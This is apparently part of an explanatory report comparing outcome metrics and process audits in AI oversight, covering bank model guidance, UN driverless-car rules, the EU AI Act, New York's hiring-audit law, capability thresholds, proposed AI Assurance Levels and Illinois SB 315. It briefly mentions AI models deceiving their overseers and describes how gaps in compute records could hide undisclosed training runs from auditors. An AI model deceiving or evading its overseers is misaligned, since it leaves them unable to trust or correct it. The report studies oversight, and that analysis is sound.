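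Bennear compared factories in states with planning laws and factories elsewhere. The comparison matters because pollution may be falling everywhere. To take invented figures, suppose factories in planning states cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 70, and those in other states cut theirs from 100 to 80. The estimated effect of the laws is then

(100 − 70) − (100 − 80) = 10 tonnes,

and not 30. Even this is correct only if both groups would have made the same cuts without the laws. States don't adopt such laws at random, and one that cares enough about pollution to require planning may also put other pressure on its factories. Firms usually estimate and report their own toxic releases, so some of a reduction can also come from changes in reporting. And a lower weight of chemicals doesn't guarantee less harm if a factory switches to something more poisonous.

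Despite these doubts, the study is encouraging for Coglianese and Crum because it suggests that making managers look at a problem can change what they do about it. They also cite research that found fewer cases of foodborne illness after the US government required food safety plans.

It is less clear how far either finding applies to AI. A factory manager who looks for ways to use less solvent will often find some, and may save money, and a juice maker knows that heat kills bacteria. But an AI developer may conscientiously study how to stop a model from deceiving its overseers and still not find a method that works. Hadfield similarly accepts that letting firms decide the level of risk does little harm where people understand the risk well, as with food, but not with a new technology that could affect almost the whole economy.

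Researchers were also able to evaluate the planning laws only because the government already collected figures on toxic releases. No similar public record exists for most of the harm that AI systems do. If regulators relied on management plans and collected no data on results, nobody could repeat Bennear's comparison for AI, and regulators might never learn whether the plans worked.

### What divides the two sides

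Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can measure a harm and trace it to a firm. Crashes are easy to count, and so are refunds paid to impostors once the real customers complain, so a government can set a limit for each. But it can't usefully set a limit on AI-assisted biological attacks and wait to see whether developers meet it. The regulator would have to rely on tests of what a model can do, which provide only indirect evidence of the risk.

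Even an obvious harm may have several possible causes. If a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts and she falls ill, the fault could lie with the model's developer, the firm that adapted the model, or the restaurant, if it never updated its list of ingredients. Under a performance rule, regulators must hold one of them responsible for the result. Under a management rule, regulators can give each a separate duty, but a customer could still fall ill even if all three followed their plans.

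People also disagree about how well regulators can judge a firm's plan. Coglianese and Crum argue that regulators know too little about AI to write detailed standards. The same ignorance would make it hard for them to notice that a plan lacks an important safeguard. Finding a gap in a plan is usually easier than writing the plan, and an inspector doesn't need to be an engineer to ask why a car company has never tested at night. But an inspector who asks whether a model's training rewarded deception needs access to the training data and enough expertise to understand it. Hadfield and Clark hand this work to private regulators, who may be able to pay for better experts, though those experts would be working with the same immature science.

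When regulators judge a system by its results, people can be harmed while the evidence accumulates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was as safe as human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about three people, and a system twice as deadly would kill about six. A regulator that tracked the results would probably step in before the sixth death, but the first victims would already be dead, and some of them would be pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Auditing plans beforehand doesn't prevent such deaths if the plans are bad, and a regulator that checks only paperwork will be slower to find out why people are dying.

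Waiting for errors does little harm in the case of refunds, because an airline can repay a customer whose money went to an impostor. A regulator could let airlines run their AI agents, then count the losses and fine any airline that exceeds the limit. It can't wait for losses from a model that might help someone make a bioweapon, so it would have to judge the developer's tests and safeguards before release, even if it isn't yet very good at judging them.

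## How do current AI oversight regimes combine metrics and audits?

Most regimes that apply to AI systems in December 2026, or soon will, combine measured results with audits of how a firm works, though the proportions vary widely. Bank and vehicle regulators have the most experience combining the two.

### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance to banks, known as SR 11-7, on the dangers of relying on a bad model. The Federal Reserve replaced it in April 2026 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and two other bank regulators issued the same text.

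Under the guidance, reviewers assess a model's *conceptual soundness* by examining its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests its developers ran. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's predictions with what happened. The bank also monitors the model in use, because customers, products and markets change.

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 260 do. The bank expected 200. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be

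√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14,

so the result is more than four standard deviations too high. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, and the number alone can't show whether the model was bad or the year was. A reviewer who learns that the developers used data only from years of economic growth has a likely explanation, and could have found it before the bank made a single loan. The check also works in the other direction. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the regulators suggest using outcomes to test the experts.

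Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing inside the bank to get the model changed. The bank's internal auditors check whether the reviewers' work was rigorous, but generally don't repeat it. If a model's errors exceed the bank's own limits, the bank may adjust it or build a new one. The same principles apply to a model from an outside supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

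The guidance is not binding. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not an AI agent that discusses disputed payments with customers. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the regulators plan to request information about generative and agentic systems.

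Extending the guidance to agents would take some work. A prediction about whether a borrower will repay can eventually be checked against what the borrower did, but an agent's conversation about a disputed payment may never produce a recorded outcome to check against.

### Self-driving cars

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human steering, combines driving tests with a safety inspection because a car can perform perfectly on a test track and still do something dangerous in a situation that nobody tested. In the text published by Lexploria, the manufacturer must satisfy a technical service, a testing organisation that works for the approval authority, which inspects the manufacturer's approach to safety, particularly for conditions that the tests leave out. For example, track tests can show whether the car keeps the minimum distance from the vehicle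 ahead, and an inspector might also ask what it would do if a mattress fell off a lorry in heavy rain. The version published by UNECE, the UN commission behind the rules, has separate annexes on the safety inspection, track tests and tests on public roads.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved broader rules for fully self-driving cars. These cars must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which examines an earlier draft, found general duties, such as not causing a collision, but no numerical performance requirements.

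A manufacturer of automated cars submits a safety case for a stated set of roads, speeds and weather. It supports the case with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads, and must show that its simulator is realistic enough to rely on. Internal and external auditors periodically examine how the company manages safety, from development until after sale. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must report critical and significant occurrences, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. Each car also stores data that investigators can retrieve.

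According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-fail tests. The choice makes sense given Kalra and Paddock's finding that no manufacturer can drive enough miles before sale to measure a death rate. Reports from cars in use can provide that measurement later. But the rules give no number, so an authority has to decide for itself how many crashes are too many.

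The rules will also work differently from country to country. European authorities test and approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it, while US manufacturers certify their own. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text verbatim.

Regulation 185, the version of the new regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News had expected the new regulation to take effect sooner, about a month after the vote.

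### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants or scoring credit, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum. A company that sells hiring software could report how often its rankings match those of experienced recruiters, and that figure could be high even if the recruiters were biased.

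The provider also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and incidents. Before sale, the AI system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed purposes, the provider does this check itself and signs a declaration. An independent assessor, called a notified body, examines some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside approval. A substantial change to the AI system requires a new assessment.

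After a system is sold, its provider must collect data on its performance and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. National authorities can demand documents and data and, under stricter conditions, source code. They can also order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market. Breaching the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

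The duties for the listed purposes were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law postponed both in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, there is therefore no record of how well this combination of metrics and audits works. On paper it covers both results and process, but the provider usually chooses the metric and performs the first audit. Much will depend on how often national authorities carry out their own checks.

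### A published number in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers some of the same hiring software but relies much more heavily on one metric, the impact ratio, which employers must publish along with each group's selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply. Employers that skip the audit or don't tell applicants about the tool face fines of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

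Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't distinguish an employer with no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

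The published ratios also have problems. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing demographic data could have pushed many of them below 0.8. Still, a job applicant in New York may be able to find a ratio and question it. The EU's rules will require a much broader examination of the same software, but applicants will not see most of the results.

### Capability thresholds

Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, have adopted *capability thresholds*. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and applies stronger safeguards if the model has it or comes close.

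In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a metric of what a model can do, rather than of harm it has done, determines how much process is needed. Under the version published in April 2025, a model with "High" capability in a field such as hacking needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

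Developers sometimes add safeguards before they know whether a model needs them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. This is a sensible response to an inconclusive test, but it depends on the developer admitting the uncertainty.

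The developer generally writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the safeguards. It can also change what happens when those safeguards are inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

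The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Anyone with accurate records can count the operations, but the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### How far could an outsider check?

Frontier developers already invite some outside testers to examine their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence such a check deserves. The levels differ in how long the auditors stay, what they can see and how much they have to take on trust.

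| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditors can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents |
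| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, full safety cases, interviews with staff | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | The internals of every model, training data, any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion |
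| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, physical hardware and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors can report that a few weeks of tests found no sign of a dangerous ability, but they rely on the company for much of the context. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also compare release checklists and records of decisions with what staff say happened. At AAL-3, auditors watch major training runs and releases as they occur, and at AAL-4 they assume the company may be trying to cheat.

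An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how sure auditors are of their conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Some proposals for AI auditing call for examining the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. The public chatbot may be well controlled while employees use an internal version with much wider permissions. A company may give an agent a new tool the week after the audit ends. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside software that chains many tool calls. And a secure public service offers little protection if a thief can copy the model from a badly guarded training system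 and run it without safeguards.

Under the proposal, each finding would also have conditions under which it expires. Auditors would reassess things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought that with large investments starting soon, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but they were very unsure of both dates.

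Part of the difficulty is proving that something doesn't exist. To rule out a secret training run, auditors need to account for the company's computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and its records explain 97% of their use over 90 days. The missing 3% is 6.48 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained work comes to

6.48 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

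This is close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a small gap in the records could hide the training of a powerful model. The records might also be false, so AAL-4 calls for logs that reveal tampering and hardware that can prove what it has run. Auditors would also take some chips apart to look for modifications.

Auditors with full access could also leak what they see. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments that let auditors test the model without copying it and prevent the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would also have to pay the auditors. AAL-4 would probably require governments to take part, since Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States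 and China.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has shown how many more problems an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Several of the people who proposed them work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for such assessments. Still, the table makes it harder for a company to present a few weeks of testing as proof that everything is under control.

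### Illinois requires an audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, a developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

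The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Each year, an independent auditor will check whether the developer complied with the Act and assess its internal controls for doing so. Developers must publish their frameworks and comply with them (DLA Piper, 2026), so the audit will largely test a company against its own plan. If a company commits in its framework to test for help with biological weapons before each release, the auditor can establish that the company ran the test and acted on the result, but the company could still pass if it set its threshold too high.

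The Act includes rules on auditors' access and on reporting and publishing results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The depth of the audits will depend on how auditors and the state apply those rules. An auditor could check compliance from documents and a few interviews, or spend months rerunning the company's tests, as auditors do at AAL-2.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore save as much as it paid in fines, and bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent.

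The laws of California and New York also require large developers to publish frameworks, but not to have outsiders audit their compliance, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, much as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. In an early version, certification gave a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Each organisation's methods would mostly have determined whether certification tested results or compliance with a plan. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could have made it harder for bad auditors to keep finding clients, but the bill did not provide for testing models or developers.

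### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An audit of internal controls examines whether a company does what it says it does. Such an audit would cover the safety of the models only if the company's controls required tests of the models.

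Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, agreed in November, covers the models' training as well as their behaviour, so it combines evidence about process and outputs.

An embedded evaluator can notice a problem while there is still time to change the training run, which a yearly auditor usually can't. But the evaluator works alongside the people it is judging, at a company that can decline to renew the arrangement. A commitment to embed evaluators would mean more if each company said in advance which findings would stop a release.

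### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What someone measures | What someone audits | Who checks, and with what access | After a bad finding | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Predictions against actual events | Model design and the bank's controls | Bank reviewers with inside access; supplier models may be closed | The bank adjusts or replaces the model | Both |
| UN vehicle rules | Driving in tests and in use | Safety management and the safety case | Company and outside auditors; authorities can ask for more tests | In approval countries, authorities can refuse or withdraw approval | Both |
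| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, on metrics the provider chooses; incidents | Quality management and technical documents | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body; authorities can demand records | Correction, withdrawal, fines | Both, but with few fixed limits |
| Local Law 144 | Selection rates and impact ratios | Little beyond the calculation | Independent auditor, using data from employers or suppliers | No penalty for a low ratio | Results |
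| Capability thresholds | Dangerous abilities | Safeguards | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers | More safeguards, a delay or limited release | Abilities, then the developer's own plan |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incidents that developers report | Compliance with the Act and internal controls | Independent auditor, under access rules in the Act | Fines of up to $3 million per violation | Mainly the developer's own plan |
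| White House Accord | No required metric | Internal controls | External auditor, on terms the accord leaves to companies | No legal penalty | The company's own plan |
| Embedded evaluators | Model behaviour in tests and internal use | Training and monitoring, in some agreements | Outside specialists, with the access each company grants | The company decides | Both, in some agreements |

Almost none of these regimes cover the airline's refund agent, which isn't a bank model, a car or a tool for screening job applicants. Refunds aren't on the EU's high-risk list, and the state laws on frontier AI apply to the company that trained the underlying model, not to an airline that uses it. Ordinary law still protects customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800, including fees, because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him that he could claim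 a discount after his flight. The tribunal compared the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy and held the airline responsible for the difference, without needing to know how the chatbot had produced the answer.
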